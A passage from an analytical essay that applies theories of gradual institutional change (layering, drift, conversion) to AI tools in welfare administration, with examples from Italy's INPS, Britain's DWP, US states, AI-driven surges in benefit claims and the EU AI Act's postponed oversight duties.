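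Hacker's article shows how easily the labels overlap. A little-noticed clause in a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits, mainly pensions, exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly. Firms rushed to set up such plans, partly to share less risk with other firms. After that they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause. Hacker calls this a textbook case of drift, and blocking revision does fit that label. But the firms also used a law mainly about pensions to escape health insurance regulation, which is close to conversion. The article itself gives changes in private workplace benefits as an example of drift in one place and of conversion in another.

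A scholar who can choose between two labels may be tempted to choose after the outcome is known, and then the label explains nothing. The theory's defenders can reply that most overlaps come from treating several events as one case. The clause, the firms' plans and the blocked revisions are separate events, and the four questions about old and new rules have clearer answers for each than for "American health insurance". The theory also predicts some overlap. Hacker expects any mode that weakens a policy's supporters to make later conversion or repeal easier, so the right label may depend on the year. Galvin and Hacker accept that drift and conversion overlap in many cases.

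Researchers can avoid choosing a mode after the fact by writing down the one they expect early and comparing it with what happens. This is possible because ambiguity, existing structures and resources are all visible before the outcome. Few case studies do this, since most start from a change that has already drawn attention. When the indicators disagree, reporting the disagreement is more useful than picking the nearest mode, and a description such as "the rule stayed and its enforcement stopped" is more informative than the word "drift".

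### Institutions that do not change

Starting from known changes also leaves out the cases where institutions did not change. The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia objects that work on gradual change explains much about how actors reshape institutions but too little about when institutions withstand them. All four cells of Mahoney and Thelen's grid contain modes of change, so the grid has no place for institutions that stay the same. Issar and Dilling (2021), in *Analyzing failed institutional change attempts*, start from the same puzzle: institutions show remarkable formal stability even though people can act strategically to change them.

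Unchanged rules alone do not refute the theory, because drift and conversion alter an institution's effects without altering its text. But if a changed text counts as change and an unchanged text counts as hidden change, no observation could show that an institution had stayed the same. The outcome indicator avoids this problem because it tests effects separately from the text. An institution has withstood pressure when its rules and effects both stay roughly the same even though someone with a motive and some resources tried to alter them.

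Mahoney and Thelen do explain stability, though less fully than change. They argue that no institution sustains itself. Its beneficiaries have to keep mobilising support and getting ambiguous rules read in their favour, as Suharto did in Indonesia by building and rebuilding coalitions over several decades. Opportunists also help by leaving the rules alone, a point Mahoney and Thelen credit to Capoccia.

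Uncertainty is another reason why nothing may happen. According to Hall, in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, people who cannot predict how they would fare under new rules may prefer the old ones even when they dislike them. People become less uncertain mainly through experience. In pension reform, policymakers were drawn to schemes that resembled ones they already knew. Habits matter too, since people who have planned their savings around one pension system have reasons to oppose any reform that would make those plans unprofitable. This part of the objection therefore seems answerable from within the same body of work, but not from the grid alone.

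### Change that nobody intended

Technology is hard to fit into a theory built around change agents, because the theory focuses on people with motives, while much of what software does to an institution follows from decisions that the people making them considered technical. Officers in the Dutch student grant department, for example, lost their discretion step by step, though no one had campaigned to take it away.

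Mahoney and Thelen do allow for unintended change, partly because people who write rules cannot foresee every situation in which others will apply them. One of their examples is American Social Security. President Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay contributions so that populist politicians could not expand the scheme recklessly, and decades later those contributions helped protect it from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

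Mahoney and Thelen's types of change agent fit accidental change less well than their modes do. The designer who turned the Dutch travel-expenses rules into an algorithm presumably meant to preserve and follow them, but still produced a reading of the Act that a court rejected. A loyal, law-abiding person who changes an institution by mistake is not an insurrectionary, a symbiont or a subversive, and is an opportunist only if the word is stretched. Three of the four modes don't need a type for such a person, because their basic definitions don't mention motive. But Mahoney and Thelen define the fourth, conversion, by the "strategic redeployment" of rules, so an accidental change of purpose fits it badly.

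Accounts of drift also differ on whether it must be intentional. Hacker and colleagues describe rules that someone deliberately holds in place. Galvin and Hacker write that drift does not require active blocking, since lawmakers may lack the votes for an update or put other matters first. Hacker allowed in 2004 that some drift is entirely unintended. The wider definition suits technology better, because a system's effects may change for years before anyone in the office measures them.

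An unintended change can become deliberate later, if somebody with the power to correct it learns of it and lets it stand. The Dutch agency may have misread the travel-expenses rules innocently, but leaving the algorithm unchanged after the court ruled would have been a decision. Minutes, complaints and audit reports can often show when that person learned of the change.

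## Layering: AI added beside human procedures

Adding an AI tool is usually easier than rewriting the procedure around it. The agency needs a budget and a contract, and ministers can truthfully say that every existing rule still applies. But an addition counts as layering only if it changes how the old rules work, so a spell-checker for officers doesn't qualify.

### How an option becomes the main route

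Suppose a housing benefit office handles 10,000 applications a year. Officers read each one, ask for missing papers and write a decision. The office buys a system that reads online applications and drafts decisions, and officers can choose whether to use it. In the first year they use it for 1,000 simple cases.

A manager notices that these cases close faster and sets the software to open every online application with a draft. An officer can still start from a blank page, but has to click past the draft and give a reason. The tool is now the default, although nobody has changed the procedure manual. When applications rise, the manager sends the extra ones to the AI route, because another thousand drafts cost much less than another officer's salary. Officers on the human route still handle the paper forms and the cases that the software can't read. The office doesn't replace experienced officers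 when they retire. New officers learn the work by checking drafts, so fewer officers could decide a case without one.

Modest rates of change are enough for the AI route to become larger than the human route. The table uses assumed rates of 40% annual growth for the AI route and 5% annual decline for the human route.

| Years after launch | AI route | Human route | AI share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
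| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 8,550 | 14% |
| 2 | 1,960 | 8,123 | 19% |
| 3 | 2,744 | 7,716 | 26% |
| 4 | 3,842 | 7,331 | 34% |
| 5 | 5,378 | 6,964 | 44% |
| 6 | 7,530 | 6,616 | 53% |

The ratio of AI cases to human cases starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.40/0.95, or about 1.47, every year. It reaches 1 after about 5.7 years, so the AI route overtakes the human route in the sixth year. At that point, the human route still has nearly three-quarters of its original cases.

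The date when the AI route overtakes the human route depends much more on the AI route's growth than on the human route's decline. If the human route kept all 9,000 cases, the AI route would still overtake it in the seventh year, so a promise not to cut the human service would delay the crossover by less than a year. If total applications stayed at 10,000 and the AI route took its extra cases from officers, it would have the majority in the fifth year. Real growth would probably slow as the easy cases ran out, so the actual dates would probably be later.

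Money follows the cases. If training and supervising officers costs the office £90,000 a year however many cases they handle, that is £10 a case at the start and £13.60 six years later. A finance team that compares the two routes will see the human one getting worse, even though its officers work exactly as they did before. Review of the drafts also gets thinner. Ten minutes for each of the first 1,000 drafts comes to 10,000 minutes a year, and if the office never adds to that, reviewers have 80 seconds for each draft in the sixth year. (A review rule that stays in force while the time for it disappears is a case of drift, which can easily follow layering.)

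### Sorting the post at Italy's welfare agency

Italy's National Social Security Institute (INPS) manages about 20.5 million pensions. *Artificial intelligence adoption in public organisations*, by Paglieri, Scalabrini and colleagues, counts 47 AI projects there, 17 in operation and 22 in development. Few published studies give as much detail on how much a welfare agency relies on AI.

The systems in use mostly sort incoming messages. From April 2021 to September 2025 a language model analysed 4.8 million certified emails, which carry much of the agency's legal correspondence, and routed 3.2 million automatically. Another system sent 507,000 of 1.8 million support tickets straight to specialists, bypassing the front office. In 2025 INPS also automated the initial document check on all 207,000 applications to a programme that reimburses study travel.

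None of these tools decides who is entitled to a benefit, but they do affect who reads a letter first and how soon. The email system has a precision of 85%, which implies that it sent about 480,000 of 3.2 million emails to the wrong place, or some 9,000 a month. INPS estimates that the system saved 136,000 hours. Sorting an email by hand takes three minutes, so sorting all 3.2 million would take 160,000 hours, and the INPS estimate is 15% less than that. It therefore seems to exclude the misdirected emails without subtracting the time staff spent finding and redirecting them. If that took 17 minutes per email, the whole saving would disappear.

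Paglieri and colleagues report that four systems together saved more than 233,000 hours, a year's work for about 133 people, and say this time went to more valuable tasks. INPS has also had prolonged hiring freezes and has fewer staff for a growing workload, so it would find it hard to go back to sorting by hand. The sorting step fits the definition of layering well. The evidence is better on volumes than on consequences. INPS's technology directorate validated the figures, but the researchers interviewed senior executives and advisers, not claimants or the staff who redirect the emails. One of the researchers had also worked for a major technology supplier to the agency for twelve years.

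### Universal Credit: a new way to choose whom to check

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. In 2022 it set up Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing claims for errors. The government has since extended the reviews to 2031, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025). The reviews are themselves a layer, since they add another check on claims the department has already accepted.

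Software was already helping to choose these claims before the latest test. A DWP unit called IRIS picks cases through automation and data matching, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing an AI model to help with the selection. DWP says that staff will make all the decisions. Researchers fear that some groups of claimants will be at a disadvantage.

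Under this arrangement, officials would do the same job, but a model would change which claimants they review. DWP expects to find something wrong in about 30% of reviewed claims, so about 700 of every 1,000 reviews examine a correct claim. If the model raised the rate to 40%, 100 fewer people with correct claims would be checked per 1,000 reviews, which is the best argument for the test. The main danger is that the department will learn only about the claims the model picks. Unless it also reviews a random sample, it can't find out which errors the model misses or whether it singles out one group without good reason.

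The test is hard to follow from outside. In October 2026 an opposition MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister gave none of these figures, replying in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That wording does not rule out a model selecting claims for review, which staff may then refer for investigation. The minister also mentioned up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff, so for now the human side of this work is growing, unlike the human route in the invented office. DWP tends to pilot new methods before expanding them, although the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published the day before the minister's reply, found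 that the department applied good practice inconsistently.

Since 2021 an older DWP model has scored requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable payments for people waiting for their first instalment. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that every applicant used to have to attend a face-to-face meeting. Now an employee examines the requests that the model rates as riskiest. Because the universal meeting has gone, this change is closer to displacement than to layering. Over three years staff rejected about 7,000 of the flagged requests, or roughly 2,300 a year, which saved less than £5 million. By comparison, DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Most of the fall in fraud on advances came from other controls.

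### AI in American benefit claims

American states are adding AI to claims work at different points. Kansas rebuilt its unemployment system in 29 months, and the new platform settles some claims automatically while staff handle those that need judgement, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Training for new employees has fallen from eight weeks to two. The software may just be easier to use than its 1970s predecessor, but new staff could also be learning less about how to decide a claim. One way to check is to give recent recruits a set of old claims and compare their decisions with those of longer-serving colleagues.

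Michigan has added an AI "case reader" to its processing of food aid applications. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes the state's assurance that all applications are subject to review. A new federal programme in Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people, uses AI to evaluate requests for prior authorisation, the approval a provider needs before treating a patient. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that about 1,000 pages of government records show widespread delays and denials of care. Cohen's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigns on digital rights and had to sue for the records. Some of the delay may come from the new approval step itself, which the agency introduced together with the AI and which would slow treatment even if people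 did all the work.

The most careful evidence comes from Colorado. When someone quits a job and claims unemployment benefit, an adjudicator decides whether the reason for leaving qualifies, and often sends follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. Many adjudicators keep their own banks of stock questions to paste and edit. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. They tested it in a randomised trial in which eight adjudicators worked on historical claims with the tool in some weeks and without it in others.

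All eight adjudicators found the tool useful. On average it saved them four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that chance could easily explain, and reviewers who didn't know which drafts had involved AI saw no overall improvement in quality. But the number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3 per questionnaire. Adjudicators sent follow-ups in 87% of claims with or without the tool, so in 1,000 claims it would add about 435 questions for workers and employers to answer. The effect is small, but it shows how a tool for officials can change the procedure for everyone else. The tool may also have improved some adjudicators' questions, since reviewers strongly preferred the AI-assisted drafts of the two who said it often suggested topics they would have missed.

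### Does human review keep the old procedure in charge?

Governments defend nearly all of these systems by saying that people make the final decision. "Real people always make the final call," a DWP spokesperson told Trendall about the advances model. If that is true in practice, the older institution still determines the outcome and the AI is only an aid.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies to test the assumption behind such promises. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking that the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight helps agencies justify faulty tools. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a tool. Dedyaev's *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) takes up this argument and adds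 that an official could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

Experiments give a more mixed picture. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. That pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit checks had just made officials wary. Paglieri and colleagues cite the work as showing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but the experiments found no evidence of it. They don't show that officials check advice well,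 either, since people may defer equally to experts and algorithms.

The eight Colorado adjudicators checked the tool's drafts, sending 22% unchanged, discarding 1% and editing the rest. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the originals. An override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that people reject, would be 1% if it counted only discarded drafts, and would miss most of the adjudicators' work. However, the adjudicators were fairly experienced, their managers had helped choose them, and they had no backlog to clear. Magesh and colleagues warn that the pattern may change in longer use.

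Allegheny County added a risk score for families to its child welfare hotline in 2016. Hotline workers still decide whether to investigate a report, but at the highest scores an investigation is the default and a supervisor has to approve any exception. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

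The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9 percentage points, compared with 20 under the tool. Human judgement therefore altered the result, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate. The workers had an advantage that many reviewers lack, because they had heard the caller's account and the model used only administrative records. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that workers' decisions changed once the tool arrived, but Allegheny is still a case of layering in which people kept a good deal of control.

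The case of DWP's advances model suggests that review can expose a fault without correcting it. The model flagged more requests from claimants aged 35 and over, but staff were less likely to reject them, so officers were evidently overruling it. The department found this discrepancy by comparing referrals with officers' decisions, and has promised to retrain the model. The model also flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, and staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at the same rate. This could mean that the model correctly identified more fraud among foreign nationals, or that officers tended to agree with it. Finding out which would require a sample of requests that officers judged without knowing the score. DWP has published the number of flagged requests that staff rejected but not the number they approved, so outsiders can't calculate an override rate.

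More accurate tools can make human review harder. People who apply for Employment and Support Allowance, a British benefit for those whose health limits their work, describe their condition in their own words, and an agent matches it to an official list. In 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced software that compared spellings and matched "chronic fatigue" to "chronic renal failure". It was right 35% of the time, and agents had to correct the rest, according to DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*. In 2024 the department switched to a small language model that compares meanings, and it now reports an accuracy of 91.4%.

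Out of 1,000 conditions, wrong matches fell from 650 to about 86. Suppose agents used to catch 95% of the errors, because they expected them, and let 33 through. If they relax now that errors are rare and catch only half, 43 will get through, more than before. The catch rates are invented, but with an old rate of 95%, the new tool improves the final record only if agents catch at least 62% of its mistakes. DWP recognises that review might not be "meaningful" and trains staff not to simply accept a match. But when it published these figures in February 2025, it had not yet done a planned check of live matches, because operations staff "seem to be content with the current accuracy".

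The older human procedure was not necessarily good. In Colorado, reviewers preferred the tool's unedited questions in 54% of comparisons and the questions adjudicators had originally sent in 31%. A human procedure can end up handling fewer cases because the alternative is better. Layering depends on whether the agency can still choose between them.

### Warning signs, and signs of harmless assistance

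Staff, auditors and claimants' organisations could look for the following signs, which are easier to interpret if the agency recorded them before the tool was introduced.

| Sign | Suggests layering | Suggests harmless assistance |
|---|---|---|
| AI route's share of cases | Rises every year and spreads to harder cases | Levels off at the simple cases the agency bought it for |
| Override rate | Falls while nobody measures the tool's errors | Moves with the tool's error rate in independent checks |
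| Minutes per review | Fall as the number of cases rises | Stay steady, or fall only for simple cases |
| Manual route | Has a long queue and few trained staff | Could take over the work at short notice |
| Demands on claimants | More questions, documents or waiting | The same or fewer |

The share of cases AI handles is the easiest sign to count but the least conclusive. INPS's email system handles two-thirds of certified emails, which would be harmless if misdirected emails reached the right desk before a deadline passed. Who bears the consequences of errors therefore matters as much as volume. Dedyaev, who compared six American welfare systems, including Allegheny's, argues that who bears them is the decisive feature of the systems' design. An assistant is much less worrying if payments continue while an officer checks its suggestion.

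An override rate is hard to interpret without the tool's error rate. Suppose reviewers in two offices each reject 5% of a tool's recommendations. In one office the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewers catch every mistake. In the other it is wrong in 15% and they catch a third. An agency can tell these situations apart by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they reject, provided that it stops the wrong ones from reaching claimants. Review times also help, because a reviewer who spends 80 seconds on a file that takes ten minutes to read cannot have read all of it.

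Outsiders rarely get this information. British departments have to publish records of their algorithms, but there were only 125 records when the Public Accounts Committee reported in 2026, and just 11 mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. DWP withholds details in 17 fields of its record of the advances model, saying they could help fraudsters. That may justify hiding the model's input data, but it is a weak reason to hide how often officers disagree with the model.

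The office needs to test the manual route in practice, because a written procedure can remain after the staff who knew it have left. It could switch the tool off for one week a year, have officers decide the applications unaided, and compare their speed and accuracy with the previous year's. If the officers can't decide that week's applications within a month, the office can no longer do without the tool.

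## Drift: unchanged rules under changed conditions

Drift happens when conditions change and nobody adjusts the rule to fit them. It can happen without any purchase or decision, whereas an office that layers AI onto its procedures has to buy or add something.

Hacker developed the idea of drift by studying American social insurance, whose designers assumed that the risks to a family's income came almost entirely from a male breadwinner's job. From the 1970s, the earnings of less skilled men fell, more jobs became temporary or part-time, more couples divorced, and women moved into paid work in large numbers. A programme could keep paying exactly what the law promised and still cover a smaller share of the risks families faced. Hacker writes that such change tends to look natural or accidental because it happens largely outside policymakers' control.

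Drift can also enlarge a programme. Galvin and Hacker describe drift as expansionary in American disability insurance and contractionary in labour law.

### The minimum wage in today's prices

Hacker and colleagues use the US federal minimum wage as their example of drift. It has been $7.25 an hour since 24 July 2009, according to the US Department of Labor. Congress did not link it to prices, so it keeps its value only if Congress votes to raise it. An economist wrote in a think-tank post, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the current gap between increases is the longest since the wage began in 1938.

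The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2009) put urban consumer prices at 215.351 for July 2009, on a scale where the 1982–84 average is 100. Its *Consumer Price Index* (2026) put them at 337.511 for October 2026. A dollar amount left unchanged between those dates would have lost about 36 percent of its purchasing power.

$7.25 × 337.511 ÷ 215.351 = $11.36

A worker would need $11.36 an hour today to buy what $7.25 bought in July 2009, which means $7.25 has lost 36% of its purchasing power. Prices rose only about 2.6% a year on average, but the gap between $7.25 and $11.36 now comes to about $8,550 a year for someone who works 40 hours every week.

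The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a higher minimum wage, puts the loss at 30%. The difference probably comes from the choice of index. For the years since 2000, the institute's *After the longest period in history without an increase* uses a "chained" index, which climbs more slowly because it allows for people switching to cheaper goods when prices rise.

Bourne and Miller (2026), in *The $7.25 Minimum Wage Myth*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, object that the federal figure is the wrong one to look at. Counting state laws and weighting by working-age population, they find that the average minimum wage rose from $7.45 in 2010 to $12.13 in 2026, a gain of 8% after inflation. Both sides can be right, because the federal rule has drifted while many states have passed higher minimums of their own. Galvin and Hacker expect this pattern, because a drifting rule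 stays in force and the people it hurts look for other places to act, where their opponents can't block them. The average is a poor guide to the situation of workers in states that never set a higher minimum, who have borne the federal minimum's full loss of value.

### What does not count as drift

Drift occurs when a rule goes unrevised and changing conditions alter its effect. Congress's failure to update the federal minimum wage is the same in every state, but it has almost no effect in a state with a $15 minimum, because workers there earn the same either way. A requirement that applicants state their date of birth could stay unchanged for fifty years without drifting, because changes around it don't alter what it does.

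Machine-learning engineers also use "drift" to mean a model's loss of accuracy. A fraud model trained on claims from 2019 may do worse on claims from 2026, because people's jobs and habits have changed. This is a fault in a tool, and retraining may fix it. It becomes institutional drift only if a rule depends on the model. If a regulation requires an interview for everyone who scores above 70, and the ageing model now gives high scores to a larger number of honest people, the regulation has a new effect although nobody has edited it. Institutional drift can also occur while the model stays as accurate as before, for example if the people who check its output have less time.

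Galvin and Hacker distinguish drift from layering and conversion, which both need someone to intervene. The Dutch student grants department computerised in small steps over decades, which fits an everyday sense of "drift" as slow change that nobody seems to have planned. It does not fit Galvin and Hacker's sense, because managers introduced something at each step, such as a template or a program.

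### Reviewers with less time

Suppose a benefits office has a rule that an official must review every proposed decision before it goes out, but the rule doesn't specify how long a review should take. The office has 20 reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on this work, or 8,400 minutes in total. With 400 cases a day, each case gets 21 minutes.

Then the office buys a system that drafts decisions, and the number of decisions rises to 2,800 a day. The purchase is layering. The rule on review still applies to every case, but the same 8,400 minutes now allow three minutes per case. A year later a budget cut halves the staff.

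| | Reviewers | Cases a day | Cases per reviewer | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 20 | 400 | 20 | 21 |
| With the system | 20 | 2,800 | 140 | 3 |
| After the budget cut | 10 | 2,800 | 280 | 1.5 |

In 21 minutes an official can read the file, compare the payslips with the claim and ring the claimant. Three minutes is enough to read the system's summary. Whatever the experiments on human review suggest about officials with time to think, an official with 90 seconds can hardly open the supporting documents. Yet the office complies with the rule in all three rows. It would need 140 reviewers to give each of 2,800 cases the 21 minutes that each case got when there were 400.

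Briefly reviewing every case can stop more errors than carefully reviewing a sample. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, or 140 a day, and a three-minute review catches 30% of its errors. The 20 reviewers then stop 42 wrong decisions a day. If they instead spent 21 minutes on each of one in seven cases, chosen at random, they would see about 20 wrong decisions and, at a catch rate of 80%, stop 16. On these invented rates, brief review of every case works better, and would do so as long as it caught more than about 11% of errors. The office may also be deciding claims much sooner than before. But each claimant now gets far less scrutiny than the rule used to provide, and nobody openly decided to reduce it.

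A limit on cases per reviewer would protect review from rising caseloads, as an inflation link would protect the minimum wage from rising prices. If the rule capped each reviewer at 40 cases a day, the 20 reviewers could clear at most 800, and the office would have to hire more reviewers or ask for a change to the cap to reach 2,800. Galvin and Hacker note that policymakers try hard to write such automatic adjustments into laws because laws are so difficult to amend later.

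Some officials already doubt that they have the resources for any review. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and only on well-protected networks. He was talking about IT and security, so his remark isn't evidence of how the department handles food aid or any other benefit. An official from US Customs and Border Protection argued for human involvement at the same event.

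Rojas's remarks show the pressure that produces drift. If an agency agrees with Rojas and repeals its review rule, the change is displacement, and legislators and claimants can object to it. Drift is quieter, because the agency keeps the rule but runs out of people to carry it out. If a manager issues guidance that "review" now means confirming the system's summary, the interpretation of the rule has changed, and Galvin and Hacker would no longer call that drift.

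### Claims that take minutes to write

Conditions can also change among the public. An appeal may be free to lodge but take a weekend to write, so many people with a small or doubtful case never appeal. Scholars of public administration call such effort an administrative burden. Legislators seldom wrote it into the rules to limit demand, but offices came to depend on it when setting staffing and budgets.

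Language models can reduce a weekend of work on a request to a few minutes. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. In most of the cases it describes, people had a chatbot write the text and then submitted it themselves, rather than using software that carries out a whole application unaided.

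The study scanned 12 countries and 13 areas of government business, from benefits and tax to freedom of information. A language model with web access listed 2,288 services that might be affected. Models then searched for evidence on each one and reviewed the record, and a human researcher decided which cases to keep. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Fewer than 4% of the candidates met all three criteria, leaving 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions.

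Officials said AI was involved in 58 of the 84 cases. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters in the German case ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefit. Most cases, however, involved ordinary users acting in good faith.

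It is uncertain how much of this AI caused, and Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of those series were rising before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The search recorded only positive cases, so it can't show what share of services has a problem. Attribution is the weakest test. Officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but can't tell when a chatbot has filled in a short form, so the count may be too low. It may also be too high, because an office with a backlog has a reason to blame AI rather than its own staffing.

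*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* does not use the theory of gradual change, but Hacker's definition of drift covers the stronger cases. If a tribunal receives and decides 1,000 appeals a month, and appeals rise by 55% while its capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by 550 a month. After a year 6,600 people are waiting, and a new appellant will wait more than six months for a hearing that used to come at once. The legal right to appeal has not changed, but it is worth less to a person who can't pay the rent in the meantime. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far, so in many of the 84 cases the rules may still work roughly as they did, and those cases would not yet be examples of drift.

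Flooding could also expand a programme. Suppose that 100,000 people are entitled to a benefit and 60,000 claim it. If AI helps another 15,000 to apply, spending rises by 25% under the same law. Those 15,000 would be receiving a benefit they were already entitled to, but the finance ministry may treat the increase as a crisis, particularly if it budgeted for the old number of claims. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its forecasts on past take-up.

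Governments had responded in 56% of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, for example to detect fake medical certificates, and made submission harder in 14. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and the Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from some internet addresses. A fee adds a new rule alongside the old right, which turns drift into layering, and it deters poor applicants most. AI tools that sort claims may shorten the queue but send more cases to each reviewer, which affects review time as worked out above. Redesigning the service would avoid both problems but can take years. Schmitz and colleagues therefore advise governments to find out which services depend on applying being difficult before a surge leaves them time only for the quick remedies.

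### Appeals against a decision that no person made

Much of the law on appeals dates from a time when a person decided each case. A claimant could ask for the official's reasons and argue that the official had overlooked something, and a superior or a judge could decide again. When software makes the decision, claimants can still appeal, but an appeal can change only the outcome of their own case, and the error may lie in code that affects thousands.

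Suppose a fault in the system wrongly refuses 2% of the 2,800 cases a day, or 56 people. If one in twenty appeals, the tribunal receives about three of these appeals a day, mixed in with unrelated ones. It may correct every one and never learn of the other 53 people.

Some laws did foresee automation. The EU's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court can therefore update an old rule by reading it differently, without a vote in parliament, but only when somebody brings it a suitable case.

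The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and it requires the authorities to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready.

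The postponement is not itself drift, because legislators openly changed a text. But it lengthens the period in which older appeal laws apply to the new systems without support from newer rules. At 2,800 cases a day, the hypothetical office would issue more than 900,000 decisions in those sixteen months. Nobody lost an existing protection, and rushed standards might have produced a worse rule. But agencies will keep buying systems and reorganising their staff in the meantime, and complying with the rule will be more expensive once the reviewers have left.

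### Does someone have to block the update?

Hacker and colleagues rightly insist that drift requires someone to be holding the rules in place. Otherwise every outdated regulation counts as drift, and the concept loses the link to power that made it useful for explaining American welfare. Galvin and Hacker find the deliberate cases the most interesting theoretically. Blocking updates to the rules suits people with unpopular aims, because voters rarely notice it and can seldom trace it to anyone.

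Galvin and Hacker's view that drift does not require active blocking is easier to defend, because the change matters for its effect on claimants. Suppose two offices both allow 90 seconds per review. In one, the finance ministry turned down three requests for more staff, and in the other, nobody asked. A definition that required blocking would put the offices in different categories, although their claimants get the same review. With AI, many of the conditions are also so new that no one has yet drafted an update that could be blocked.

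Whether anyone is blocking an update matters more for predicting what happens next. If nobody has opposed it, an audit report may be enough to bring it about. If someone gains from the outdated rule, the report will change little unless the people who lose can organise. Galvin and Hacker expect them to try and to form new groups, but also warn that workarounds create new problems. For instance, if claimants' advisers respond to cursory reviews by using AI to write more appeals, they would add to the same reviewers' workload.

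A lack of blocked proposals is weak evidence that nobody is blocking change. As Hacker points out, powerful groups can also keep a question off the agenda. Managers who know that the finance ministry refuses every request for staff will stop asking.

### Warning signs

An agency already holds most of the records needed to detect drift, though often in different departments.

| Sign | What to record | Suggests drift | Possible innocent explanation |
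|---|---|---|---|
| Workload per reviewer | Cases per reviewer per day, minutes per case | Cases rise while the duty to review stays the same | The cases have become simpler |
| Age of the governing rule | Last change to the text or its official interpretation | The rule is older than the system or the surge in claims | The rule is general enough to work in both conditions |
| Updates proposed and blocked | Staffing requests, draft amendments, who refused them | Repeated refusals while the effect worsens | The proposals were poor, or another remedy worked |
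| Appeal backlog | Number waiting, months to a hearing, share that succeed | The wait grows under the same rules | A temporary shock, such as a recession |

Workload is the best early sign of drift because it changes before claimants feel any harm. It can mislead when, as is common, software settles the easy claims by itself and leaves the harder ones for people. A steady 21 minutes per case then means a less thorough review than before.

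A rule's age is little help in detecting drift without the date when conditions changed. The federal minimum wage lost about a third of its value over 17 years, while the duty to review in the invented office lost most of its effect in about a year, between the purchase of the system and the budget cut. An auditor who looked only for rules older than ten years would miss the second case.

Records of refused updates are the best evidence of who is responsible for drift. Budget requests often reveal more than bills, since an agency may need reviewers more than it needs a new clause in the law. If a file contains no refusals, researchers should ask managers what they wanted but did not request.

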